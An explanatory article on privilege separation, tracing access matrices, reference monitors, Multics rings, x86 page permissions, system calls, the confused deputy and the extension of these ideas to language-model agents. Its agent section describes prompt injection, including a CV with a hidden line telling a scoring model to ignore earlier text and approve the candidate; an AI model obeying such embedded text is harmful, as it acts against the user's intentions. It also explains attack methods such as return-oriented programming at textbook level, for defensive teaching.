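# Security contexts and privilege separation, from processor rings to AI systems

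## Trust levels, security contexts and what enforces them

Privilege separation means giving a computer's users and programs different amounts of authority, and building the system so that none of them can increase their own. It developed in the 1960s, when many people first had to share one machine, and is now used in processors, operating systems, networks and databases. Engineers are trying to extend it to software built on language models, which read trusted instructions and untrusted text as one stream.

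A request's authority comes from where it originates, and its wording adds none. Suppose that Bob, an ordinary user of a shared computer, opens a word processor and types the command an administrator would use to delete somebody's account. The word processor simply stores the characters as text. If Bob types the same line at a command prompt, which is meant for running commands, the operating system still refuses to delete the account, because it has a record that the line came from a program acting for Bob, and Bob has no right to delete accounts. When the administrator types the same line at a prompt, the operating system deletes the account.

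*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes an idealised system in which programs share no memory and communicate only by messages. The system itself puts the sender's number at the front of each message. If program 6389 sends 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender chooses the last three numbers but cannot affect the first. If program 7012 tries to impersonate 6389 by sending 6389, 31, 45, 9, the recipient gets 7012, 6389, 31, 45, 9 and treats the false number as data. A program's number does not need to be secret. In Lampson's example, one user shouts it across the room to another, which is safe because a person who overhears it can admit program 6389 but cannot impersonate it.

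### Protected memory and inert data

A trust level is a rank or class that determines what a program or piece of data may affect. "A user's data can never reach a higher trust level" can mean two things, and a system can satisfy one but violate the other.

A system can prevent a user's program from reading or changing memory that belongs to the operating system or to another user. Hardware does most of the enforcement. Lampson's simplest example is a processor with a supervisor state and a user state. The processor lets a program operate input and output devices, reset the limits on memory and halt the machine only in supervisor state. Processor rings extend this idea to a numbered series of levels. IBM's OS/360 MVT had one supervisor context and at most 15 user contexts because the hardware protected memory with four-bit keys, which have sixteen possible values.

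Privilege separation can also mean that a user's data cannot act as a command, which memory protection does not ensure. For example, a mail program might run with an administrator's authority and carry out any line of an incoming message that begins with the word "run". A stranger could then run commands with that authority just by sending a message. Memory protection would not stop this, because the mail program is allowed to read its own inbox and the stranger touches no protected memory. Conversely, a program that treats all its input as inert text can still be compromised if another program on the same machine can overwrite its instructions.

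### Principals, processes and the kernel

A principal is a person, organisation or program in whose name a computer acts. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability and used "user" more loosely for the individual behind some set of activities. A process is a running program together with the memory it is using. If Bob is running a word processor and a command prompt, he is the principal and the two running programs are processes acting for him.

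A process's authority is the set of actions it can take. Its security context is the system's record of who is acting and at what trust level, stored where the process cannot change it. On an ordinary computer, this record is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs with full control of the machine. A process normally has to go through the kernel to open a file, use the network or start another process.

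In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) describe every request as arriving over a channel, which may be the cable from a user's terminal, a link to another machine or a process's call to the kernel. Authentication means working out from the channel which principal is responsible for the request. Authorization is the separate step of determining who is trusted to have access. Within one machine, authentication is easy once a user has logged in, because the operating system implements every channel and can identify the principal behind each process. It is much harder across a network, where a request may have passed through several machines that deserve different amounts of trust.

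### The access matrix

Authorization needs a rule to consult, and the standard way to write one down is an access matrix. Lampson's paper has an early version. Each row belongs to a principal, each column to an object (a file, a device, another process), and each cell lists the operations that the principal may perform on the object. A small one might look like this:

| | Payroll file | Bob's letter | List of accounts |
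|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | none | none | read, write |
| Alice, payroll clerk | read, write | none | read |
| Bob | none | read, write | read |

The system grants a request by principal *p* to perform operation *r* on object *o* exactly when *r* is in *A*[*p*, *o*], where *A* is the matrix. When a process acting for Alice asks to write to the payroll file, the system finds "write" in Alice's row under that file and allows the request. When a process acting for Bob asks to read the same file, the system finds an empty cell and refuses. It would refuse even if Bob's letter consisted entirely of the sentence "Bob may read the payroll file", because the check doesn't use the letter's contents. The deletion that Bob attempted at the command prompt fails in the same way, because it needs "write" on the list of accounts and Bob's row has only "read".

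Cells have to change over time, so the rules for editing the matrix matter as much as its contents. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty with a question about an imaginary user: is there any way that O'Hara could access file X? Answering it requires checking O'Hara's present rights, then whether O'Hara can change the rights on file X, then whether O'Hara can change the list of people who can change them, and so on. Lampson put the power to edit into the cells themselves. A program with "owner" access to an object can hand out any right to it. A program with an ordinary right can pass that right on only if the right carries a copy flag. Lampson included the flag because, without it, nothing would stop a buggy subordinate program from giving access away.

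Real access matrices are enormous and mostly empty, so systems seldom store them whole. Some systems store each column with its object, as an access control list of the principals who may use it. Others store each row with its principal, as a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and grant access to it.

### The reference monitor

An access matrix has no effect unless some component enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every access against the policy. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. Most earlier defences aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed that the attacker already had a legitimate account and could write and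 run any program.

The panel set three requirements for a working monitor: it must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The advantage an attacker gains depends on which requirement is not met.

An attacker who can reach the data by a path that avoids the monitor does not need to defeat its check. Anderson therefore concluded that if a system suspends checking for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

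If the monitor always runs but is open to tampering, Bob can write "read" into the empty cell under the payroll file. The monitor then correctly applies the altered table and grants his next request. This may be worse than a missing check, because each later access looks legitimate.

Excessive size gives an attacker good odds, because a large body of code probably contains mistakes and the attacker needs only one that opens a way in. The owner cannot establish that no such mistake is left. Anderson's panel was sceptical of testing by "tiger teams", groups who attack a system to find its flaws. Every such team the panel knew of had got in, and the panel pointed out that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

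The study applied all this to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined a user's program to its own area of memory and so acted as a kind of reference monitor. But the program had to call on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, with the bounds check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system was open to tampering. The study made similar criticisms of every other system on the market, and held that there was little chance of adding security afterwards to a system designed without it.

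The study listed the limits of the reference monitor. A monitor depends on the system identifying its users correctly, on working hardware, and on guards and locks that protect the building and the communication lines. If a thief logs in with the administrator's password, the monitor allows everything in the administrator's row of the matrix. A monitor also doesn't protect against the people who build it. A programmer can leave a "trap door", a hidden way to suspend the controls, so the panel wanted cleared staff to write the security code in a secure environment.

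### The trusted computing base

Anderson's remark about exempt programs leads to the broader idea of a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the policy. "Trusted" here means only that the policy depends on these components, whatever their quality. On the HIS 635, the trusted computing base therefore included all the parts of GCOS III that ran without the bounds check.

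One practical way to find the boundary is to ask what each component could do if an attacker had written it. A hostile word processor running with Bob's authority could ruin his letter but could not open the payroll file, so it is outside the base for payroll. A hostile kernel could open anything, so the kernel is inside. In a less obvious example from Lampson and colleagues, a computer can fetch a digitally signed message from untrusted storage and still be confident of who signed it, because altering the message would invalidate the signature. The storage is therefore outside the base, while the code that checks signatures is inside it.

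Lampson and colleagues note that components outside the trusted computing base can still do harm by failing. For example, the storage may lose a message, and the system may then turn away a legitimate user. But in a well-designed system, such a failure never grants access that the policy denies, a property they call "fail-secure".

### Four design principles

In 1975, when nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Four of them are the most relevant to trust levels.

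Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should have only the authority the job needs. It limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody has misused a privilege. The matrix above follows this rule for the administrator, who manages accounts and has no access to payroll. But the rule is hard to satisfy in full. The matrix's rows stand for people, so Bob's word processor runs with all of Bob's authority when it needs access to only one letter.

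Complete mediation requires a system to check every access. It restates Anderson's demand that the monitor always run, and Saltzer and Schroeder spelled out what that involves. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, maintenance and shutdown as well as normal running. It also gives reason to doubt the common practice of saving work by checking once and remembering the result. If a file's owner withdraws Bob's access while he has the file open, the remembered result is out of date, and the system must either let him carry on or cut him off in the middle of his work.

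Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, so an empty cell is a refusal. This makes mistakes easier to notice. When somebody forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the mistake soon gets fixed. If the system instead relies on a list of prohibitions, a forgotten entry lets someone in, and normal use may never reveal it.

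Least common mechanism is the advice to minimise the machinery that many users share and depend on. Any shared component, especially one with shared variables, could carry information from one user to another, and it has to satisfy every user. If a new function could go either in the supervisor or in a library that each user runs separately, Saltzer and Schroeder would choose the library, because a user who distrusts it can replace it or not use it.

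They did not consider any of these absolute. A design that violates one needs careful review, but the violation may turn out to be harmless.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It produces longer text by adding each new token to the sequence and predicting again. The context window is the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. The operator of an AI application places a system prompt at the start of the window, with instructions such as "be concise" or a description of the model's job. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can act with, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or email. In the usual cycle, as *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent software adds the user's request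 after the system prompt and sends both to the model. The model returns a decision, such as a call to a tool, and the tool's response goes into the same context. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) attributes many weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that a language model obeys as if it were an instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that instructions hidden in websites and databases can make an agent act against its user's intentions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore everything earlier and approve the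 candidate for interview.

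## How the processor keeps programs out of the kernel

Processor designers come close to Anderson's reference monitor for memory access by putting the check in the circuits that locate each word of memory. Multics, a system that let many people share one large computer, had an early and unusually thorough version of this check. MIT developed Multics with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) described a new processor for Multics.

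### Multics and its eight rings

Multics divided memory into segments, each holding something like one program or one file. A program referred to a word of memory by a segment number and a position within the segment. To find the word, the processor looked up the segment's descriptor, a table entry that gave the segment's physical location. Each user's process had its own table. Before adding a segment to the table, the supervisor (the Multics kernel) looked for the user's name on the segment's access control list. It then copied the read, write and execute flags from the list into the descriptor.

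These flags apply equally to every program in a process, which is sometimes too coarse. In an example from Schroeder and Saltzer, user A lets user B consult a sensitive file only through A's program, which logs each request. B's process therefore needs access to the file only while A's program is running. The same problem arises with the supervisor, which runs as part of B's process and handles data that B's own programs must not access.

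Rings let a process's authority change as it moves from one program to another. A Multics process always executed in one of eight rings, and the processor kept the number of the current ring in a register. The rings were nested, so whatever a process could do in one ring, it could also do in every lower-numbered ring. Ring 0 therefore had the most authority and ring 7 the least.

Each descriptor held three ring numbers, with R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3. If the matching flag was on, they set these limits:

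- Rings 0 to R1 may write to the segment.
- Rings R1 to R2 may execute it.
- Rings 0 to R2 may read it.
- Rings R2+1 to R3 may only call it through a gate, a fixed entry point.

Suppose that a library of shared routines has R1 = 1, R2 = 3 and R3 = 5, with all its flags on. Programs in rings 1, 4 and 6 then have very different access to it:

| Caller's ring | Write (0–1) | Execute directly (1–3) | Read (0–3) | Enter through a gate (4–5) |
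|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | not needed |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |

The program in ring 4 can use the library but cannot read it. This would suit the owner of a proprietary compiler, one of the paper's examples of a program that users might want to protect. When the call goes through the gate, the process moves to ring 3, the top of the range for execution, and returns to ring 4 afterwards.

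Ring 0, the most powerful ring, can read and write this library but cannot execute it. Without this lower limit on execution, a supervisor that jumped by mistake into code meant for a less trusted ring would run that code with the supervisor's authority. Because R1 is both the upper limit for writing and the lower limit for execution, a segment is both writable and executable in at most one ring.

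The rings would give no protection if a program could choose its own ring numbers, so Multics prevented a program in ring *n* from setting R1, R2 or R3 below *n* on any segment. A program in ring 4 could therefore create new code for rings 4 to 7, but not code that would run in ring 3.

Multics put the most basic supervisor functions, such as access control and input/output, in ring 0. Accounting and file system searches went in ring 1, so programmers could change them without rechecking ring 0. Ordinary programs ran in ring 4. Users could put their own protected programs, such as a logging program, in rings 2 and 3, and could test unfinished or borrowed code in ring 5. Programs in rings 6 and 7 had no access to the supervisor's gates. A teacher's grading program in ring 4 might run a student's program in ring 6.

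Nested rings protect a program only from programs in higher-numbered rings. If A's program runs in ring 3 of B's process and B's programs run in ring 4, B's programs cannot interfere with A's, but A's program can access everything that B's programs can. Schroeder and Saltzer conceded that rings make no provision for "mutually suspicious programs" within one process, but accepted this because nesting made the design easy to understand and cheap to build.

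The overhead of moving between rings also affected how people used them. On the older Honeywell 645, every crossing went through supervisor software, so Multics at first had only two supervisor rings and one user ring, and for a while its developers merged the two supervisor rings. This affected security by increasing the amount of code with full authority. In the package for controlling typewriter terminals, for example, only copying data to and from shared buffers and starting the device needed protection, but the whole package ran in the lowest-numbered ring. The new processor handled calls into a more trusted ring, and the returns from them, without supervisor software.

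### Processor modes and privileged instructions

The x86 processors in most personal computers and servers have a simpler version of the same idea. Intel's (2023) manual for system programmers describes four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3 and usually called rings. The kernel runs at level 0 and applications at level 3. The processor keeps the current privilege level in two bits of the register that identifies the code it is running.

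A program cannot write a lower number into those bits itself. The level drops only when control passes to an entry point the kernel chose in advance, for example through a gate, a system-call instruction or an error the kernel must handle.

Some instructions work only at level 0, including those that halt the processor, load its control registers and set where it finds the kernel's error handlers. If Bob's word processor reaches a halt instruction, the processor does not execute it and instead raises a general-protection exception, which hands control to the kernel.

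### A read that fails

Modern systems control memory mainly through pages, which are blocks of a fixed size, usually 4,096 bytes. A program uses virtual addresses, and the processor translates them into physical ones by consulting page tables that the kernel maintains for each process. On a 64-bit x86 processor, the entry for a page contains its physical address and a set of permission bits. Four of these bits do most of the work:

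- **Present** (bit 0): if it is 0, the address has no translation.
- **Writable** (bit 1): if it is 0, programs cannot write to the page.
- **User/supervisor** (bit 2): if it is 0, only the kernel can use the page.
- **No-execute** (bit 63): if it is 1, the processor will not run instructions from the page.

A kernel might set them as follows:

| Page contents | Present | Writable | User | No-execute |
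|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's instructions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program's data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel's data, including page tables | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The page tables form a tree, typically with four levels, and the stricter setting applies if the levels differ. A program can use a page only if every entry on the path to it has the user bit set, and a single no-execute bit anywhere on the path prevents execution.

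Suppose that Bob's program, running at level 3, tries to read a word of the kernel's data:

1. The processor looks for the address in a small cache of recent translations. If it finds nothing, it goes to the top page table, whose location is in a control register called CR3, and uses successive parts of the address to choose an entry at each level.
2. The last entry has its present bit set to 1, so a translation exists. But its user bit is 0, so the page is for the kernel only.
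3. The current privilege level is 3, so this is a user-mode access, and the processor must refuse it. According to Intel, all the checks happen before the memory cycle starts.
4. The processor raises a page fault with an error code of 5, or 101 in binary. Reading from the right, the digits mean that the page was present but its permissions did not allow the access, that the access was a read, and that it came from user mode.
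5. The processor switches to level 0 and runs the kernel's page-fault handler, which will normally terminate Bob's program.

If the present bit had been 0, the error code would have been 4. The program has often done nothing wrong in this case, because the kernel may have moved one of the program's own pages to disk. The kernel then loads the page, updates the page table and restarts the instruction.

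Step 3 describes what the processor is supposed to do, but some processors briefly used the forbidden data before the fault took effect, which made the Meltdown attack possible.

### Why a program cannot go around the check

The permission bits are in the same table entry as the physical address. A program's instructions contain only virtual addresses, so the processor must read that entry to find the memory. Schroeder and Saltzer had earlier noted that the Multics processor had to examine the descriptor on every reference anyway, so checking the flags added little work. Intel's processors make the checks in parallel with translation, with no loss of speed. This removes one reason to turn off checking for selected programs, as GCOS III did for much of its own code.

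Bob's program might try to change the page tables instead, but they are in pages that only the kernel can use, so the write fails in the same way as the read above. The program could build a false set of tables in its own memory, but the instruction that loads their address into CR3 is privileged, as is the one that turns paging off. The program can request changes to its memory mappings, which the kernel can grant or reject. Rowhammer attacks bypass these protections by disturbing the memory chips until stored bits flip, including bits in page tables.

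A disk or network controller can write to memory without going through a program's page tables, so input/output devices need separate controls. Multics let only ring 0 start input or output. Many modern machines also have a unit that translates and checks the addresses devices use.

The cache of translations weakens the guarantee slightly. It stores permissions along with addresses, so if the kernel withdraws a program's permission to write to a page, the processor may keep applying the old permission until the kernel clears the cached entry. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks therefore applies to hardware too, and the kernel's programmers have to make sure the kernel clears outdated entries correctly.

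By default, the kernel can read and write every page in the tables. This is convenient, but an attacker may exploit a kernel bug to misuse that access. Intel has added settings that restrict the kernel. One stops the kernel from writing to read-only pages. Another stops it from executing instructions in user pages, an accident that Multics prevented with its lower limit on execution. A third stops it from reading or writing user data unless it explicitly lifts the restriction.

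### Why most systems use two rings

Windows, Linux and macOS use only two of the processor's four privilege levels, 0 and 3. One reason is that a page-table entry has a single privilege bit, and Intel's processors treat levels 0, 1 and 2 all as supervisor mode for paging. If a kernel ran a device driver at level 1 and relied on page permissions alone, the driver could not execute privileged instructions, but it could overwrite the page tables and take control of the machine. Separating levels 0, 1 and 2 would require segments, but in 64-bit mode the processor no longer checks the limits of code and data segments.

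Portability was another reason for using only two privilege levels. Early versions of Windows NT had to run on several kinds of processor, some of which had only two levels, so its designers used two on all of them. But OS/2 used three of the x86 rings, and OpenVMS used four modes on its own hardware.

Separate page tables also provide much of the protection people might want from extra rings. Bob's and Alice's programs both run at level 3, but neither can reach the other's private memory, because each process's tables map only its own pages and those the kernel shares with it. This protects mutually suspicious programs from each other, which rings cannot do, provided that the programs run in different processes.

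### Levels below the kernel

A hypervisor is a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, each in its own virtual machine. It needs more authority than their kernels, but each kernel was written to run in ring 0, the most privileged ring. Before processors had special support for hypervisors, a hypervisor could run a guest kernel in ring 1. The guest's privileged instructions then failed, and the hypervisor carried out a safe equivalent of each.

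Intel and AMD later added a separate mode for hypervisors. A guest kernel now runs in ring 0, but in a restricted mode where the hypervisor controls what ring 0 can do. People sometimes call the hypervisor's level "ring −1", although the processor has no ring with that number.

The hypervisor controls memory with a second set of page tables. A guest kernel manages its own tables, but the processor then translates the "physical" addresses in them into real ones through the hypervisor's tables, which have their own permissions. If a guest kernel maps one of its programs to page 500, the hypervisor's tables may place that page at real page 90,500, and another guest's page 500 somewhere else. A hostile guest kernel can rewrite all its own tables but not the hypervisor's, so it can reach only the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to it.

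Arm processors, which most phones use, make these levels explicit and number them in the opposite direction, so a higher number means more authority. In the 64-bit design, applications run at exception level 0, the operating system at level 1, the hypervisor at level 2 and a small firmware monitor at level 3.

Each new level protects against the one above it and adds another component that everything above depends on. A flaw in the hypervisor can expose all its guests at once, so the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base of every system it runs.

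### Memory that is writable or executable, but not both

User and supervisor bits keep Bob's program out of the kernel, but they don't stop a stranger from taking over the program by sending it data. In a classic attack, the program copies an incoming message into a space too small for it. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the return address, which records where the program should continue when the current function ends. The attacker sets this address to point into the message, where he has placed machine instructions. When the function ends, the processor jumps there and runs the attacker's data as code.

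The no-execute bit blocks that last step. The message is in a data page, so trying to fetch an instruction from it causes a page fault. The older 32-bit form of x86 paging has no such bit, so a program can generally execute any page it can read.

Intel leaves it to the operating system to choose which pages have the bit set. The processor allows a page to be both writable and executable, but the usual policy is that no page may be both at the same time. An attacker who can write to a program's memory then cannot run what they have written or alter the instructions that do run.

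This rule is hard for some legitimate programs to follow. A web browser speeds up JavaScript by translating it into machine instructions while a web page is open, so it has to write code and then run it. It can comply by writing the instructions to a memory page and then having the kernel make that page executable and read-only. But the kernel cannot distinguish good instructions from bad ones, so an attacker who gets his own bytes into the memory page before the switch will have them executed.

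A more general way around the rule is to reuse code already in the program. Suppose an executable page contains a short sequence of instructions that copies the next value on the stack (the memory that holds return addresses and temporary values) into a register and then returns, and a library contains a function that starts the program whose name the register points to. The attacker's message overwrites the stack with the address of the short sequence, then the address of the text "/bin/sh" (the name of a command shell), then the address of the library function. When the current function ends, the processor jumps to the short sequence, which puts the address of "/bin/sh" in the register and returns to the library function, which starts the shell.

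The page permissions allow every step of this attack. All the instructions come from executable pages that nobody has altered, and the attacker has written only to data pages. The three values he wrote there determine which instructions run and in what order. Chaining such fragments is called return-oriented programming, and longer chains can perform almost any computation if the program contains enough suitable code.

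The attack does not change the privilege level, so the shell runs at level 3 with the authority of the program the attacker took over. He can read Bob's letter but not the kernel's memory. If the overflow is in the kernel itself, the same technique lets him run code at level 0, and only a hypervisor, if the machine has one, can contain him.

Operating systems make code reuse harder by loading programs at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know which values to write. This fails if another flaw reveals an address. Intel has also added shadow stacks, which hold a second copy of each return address. When a function ends, the processor compares the two copies and raises an exception if they differ. Ordinary write instructions cannot change a shadow stack, because its pages have a special combination of permission bits. In the example above, the processor would stop at the first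 false return address.

Shadow stacks protect only return addresses. Programs also store the addresses of functions in ordinary data, and an attacker who overwrites one of those can redirect the program without changing a return address, so other defences have to check jumps to stored addresses. An attacker may not need to redirect the program at all. If he can change a variable that records whether a user has logged in, the program will let him in while running its own instructions in their intended order.

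## How a program asks a more trusted program to act for it

Bob's word processor runs at level 3, so it cannot operate the disk or the screen itself. To save his letter, it makes a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the work. The kernel then acts with far more authority than Bob has, using details that Bob's program supplied. Processors make entering the kernel fairly safe, but handling the caller's details safely has proved much harder.

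### A system call, step by step

MIT's lecture notes *System Call Entry/Exit* (2025) follow one system call through xv6, a small teaching operating system for RISC-V processors. The command shell prints its two-character prompt by calling write() with three arguments: the number of an open output (here 2, the screen), the address of the text, and the text's length.

1. The program puts the arguments into registers, the processor's own small storage slots. The output number goes in a0, the address in a1 and the length in a2. Register a7 gets 16, which is xv6's number for write().
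2. The program executes ecall, the system-call instruction. The processor switches to supervisor mode, records where the program had got to, postpones interrupts and jumps to the address in a register called stvec.
3. The kernel code at that address saves the program's registers, switches to a stack in kernel memory and loads the kernel's page tables.
4. The kernel looks up number 16 in a table of functions and calls the one for write().
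5. That function checks the arguments, including whether output 2 is open and whether the text is in the program's own memory. It then copies the text and sends it to the screen.
6. The kernel stores the result (2, for two characters written) in the saved copy of a0, restores the program's registers and page tables, and executes sret. The processor returns to user mode and carries on after the ecall.

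A program passes system-call arguments in registers because, as a University of San Francisco (2026) lecture explains, the kernel is about to stop using the program's stack. A program can point its stack register at any address, so if the kernel kept using that stack, it might overwrite memory the program chose. The x86 system-call instruction leaves the stack register unchanged, so some of the first instructions in the Linux kernel's *entry_64.S* save the program's stack address and load the kernel's own. The Linux kernel's *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)* describes a newer x86 design that sets up the full supervisor context as part of the entry.

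The caller chooses the service by putting a number in a7, but it cannot choose the entry point, because only supervisor-mode code can change stvec. If Bob's program could pick the address, it could enter the kernel just after the instructions that check the arguments, and the kernel would act on unchecked arguments. If ecall raised the privilege level without jumping, the program's next instruction would run with the kernel's authority and could load false page tables. An ordinary jump to a kernel address doesn't give the program that authority, because it leaves the privilege level unchanged.

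A Multics segment could have many entry points. The programmer placed all of a segment's gates at its start, and the segment's descriptor held the number of gates. If a segment had five gates, a program in a higher-numbered ring could call locations 0 to 4, and the processor refused a call to any other location. The processor also chose the stack based on the new ring number, so the caller could not influence the choice.

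### A pointer from the caller

The second argument to write() is a pointer, the address of the data to be written. Suppose Bob's program opens its own file and calls write() with the address of kernel memory that holds Alice's password. The program cannot read that memory itself, but the kernel can, and the kernel does the reading during a system call. Without a further check, the kernel would copy Alice's password into Bob's file.

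The read() call is more dangerous because the kernel writes incoming data to the address the caller gives. Bob could give the address of the kernel's record of who he is. In both cases the page permissions work as designed, but the processor checks them against the kernel's authority, although Bob's is the relevant one.

### The effective ring

Multics solved this in hardware. The processor checked each access as if the program were running in the effective ring, the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address.

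A Multics caller passed its arguments as a list of indirect words, which are words in memory that contain addresses. It left the location of the list in a pointer register. Pointer registers and indirect words each had a field for a ring number. When an instruction reached its data through one pointer register and one indirect word, the processor calculated:

effective ring = max(current ring, ring in the pointer register, ring in the indirect word, R1 of the segment that holds the indirect word)

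R1 is the highest-numbered ring that may write to a segment, so the last term covers every program in the process that could have altered the indirect word, whether or not one did.

Suppose a ring-1 accounting routine calculates a user's bill and writes the total to an address the caller supplies. A hostile program in ring 4 supplies the address of the accounting table, which only rings 0 and 1 may write to. It also puts a 0 in the indirect word's ring field to make the address look as if it came from the supervisor.

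1. The routine tries to store the total through the pointer register. The current ring is 1, but the caller loaded the register in ring 4, and the processor never lets a register's ring number fall below the ring of the program that loads it. The effective ring is now 4.
2. The processor checks that ring 4 may read the argument list. It may, because the list is in the caller's own segment.
3. The processor reads the indirect word. The forged 0 has no effect, because the calculation takes the maximum. The list's segment has R1 = 4, so the effective ring would have been 4 even if the pointer register had held a lower number.
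4. The processor compares ring 4 with the accounting table's limit for writing, which is ring 1. It refuses the write and transfers control to the supervisor.

If the caller instead passes an address in its own data, where ring 4 may write, the same instruction succeeds. The routine can also update the accounting table through its own pointer, because the effective ring is then 1. The result therefore depends on where the address came from, and the routine's programmer does not have to write code to check the address.

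The ring number stays with an address when a program copies it in the normal way. If the ring-1 routine passes the caller's pointer to a ring-0 routine, the processor still checks it at ring 4. The one exception Schroeder and Saltzer note is that a routine can lower the number by deliberately clearing the ring field of an indirect word. The scheme covers only addresses, so if a caller supplies a plain number that the routine uses as an index into its own table, the routine has to check that number itself. Some recent designs for AI agents likewise track which sources could have influenced a value.

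### How modern kernels check pointers

The processors that run Linux have no effective ring, so the kernel's programmers have to write the check themselves. Before the kernel uses a caller's pointer, a function called access_ok() confirms that the whole range of addresses is in the part of memory reserved for user programs. Because there are only two privilege levels, this check does much of what the Multics comparison did. Special routines then copy the data between the program's memory and the kernel's, and return an error if an address has no usable page.

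Programmers can forget a check that the hardware does not make. In *unsafe_put_user() turns out to be unsafe*, Corbet (2017) describes a case in waitid(), a system call that reports how a child process ended. The kernel has to write several values to an address that the caller supplies, and checking before each write is slow. Linus Torvalds had added faster write functions that skip the checks, with "unsafe" in their names to warn programmers to check the address range first. Al Viro, a veteran kernel developer, rewrote waitid() to use them but left out the call to access_ok(), which makes that check. Any local user could then make the kernel overwrite part of its own memory with the results.

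This was the first use of the fast write function in the main Linux kernel. The change also triggered a separate bug, which led Torvalds to examine the same code, but nobody noticed the missing check. The developers fixed the omission before many machines were running the affected versions. One reader of Corbet's article suggested building the check into the function that must be called before the fast writes anyway, and the kernel developers later did so.

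### When a value changes after the check

A check can also be correct and then go out of date. A program may have several threads, which run at the same time and share its memory, so one thread can alter data while the kernel is handling another thread's system call. Suppose that Bob's program passes the kernel a message that begins with its own length:

1. The kernel reads the length, 64 bytes, finds it acceptable and sets aside 64 bytes of kernel memory.
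2. Another of the program's threads changes the length to 4,096.
3. The kernel reads the length again and copies 4,096 bytes into the 64-byte space, overwriting 4,032 bytes of other kernel data.

Every address in the message belongs to Bob's program, so the access_ok() check passes. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug, or a double fetch when a kernel reads the same user data twice. The effective ring would not prevent it either. The Multics processor checked permissions at the moment of each access, so a program could not swap an address between the check and the access, but the processor did not check whether a length had changed.

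The remedy is to copy the data into kernel memory once, then check and use only the copy. The Linux kernel's *uaccess.rs*, an interface for kernel code written in Rust, makes this the easiest approach. Its reader object moves forward with each read, so the next read starts where the last one ended. To read the same bytes twice, a programmer has to create a second reader. The file's documentation includes an example of the mistake, in which one function validates the user's data and another then fetches it again.

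*SafeFetch*, by Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida, protects kernel code that has this bug without finding and rewriting it. Earlier defences were slow because they made the processor interrupt any attempt to write to a page that a system call was using. *SafeFetch* keeps the first copy of whatever the kernel fetches and supplies that copy again if the kernel repeats the read during the same call. The prototype added an average of 4.4% to the running time of LMBench, a set of tests of basic operating system functions.

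The same race affects file names. Suppose a program with an administrator's authority checks that Bob may write to a file called "report" in his directory, then opens "report" by name. If Bob replaces the file with a link to the payroll file between the check and the open, the program opens the payroll file.

### The confused deputy

A file name can mislead a trusted program even if nothing changes between the check and the use. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

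Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. A user could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had a home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

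A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Checking the deputy's identity cannot catch the trick, because the identity is genuine. The request to open BILL did come from the compiler, which had permission to write in SYSX.

Hardy considers having the compiler check the file names that users give it. It could reject files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject everything in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code for debugging output. It could reject BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until the staff added the license.

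Changing the operating system's rule does not work either. Suppose that the user has no rights of their own in SYSX. There are then four relevant requests:

| Rule for opening a file | Statistics to STAT | Debugging output to user's own file | Debugging output to BILL | Debugging output to STAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct result* | *allow* | *allow* | *refuse* | *refuse* |
| User must have access | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse |
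| User or compiler must have access (Tymshare's rule) | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Same, but compiler's license covers only STAT | allow | allow | refuse | allow |
| User and compiler must both have access | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

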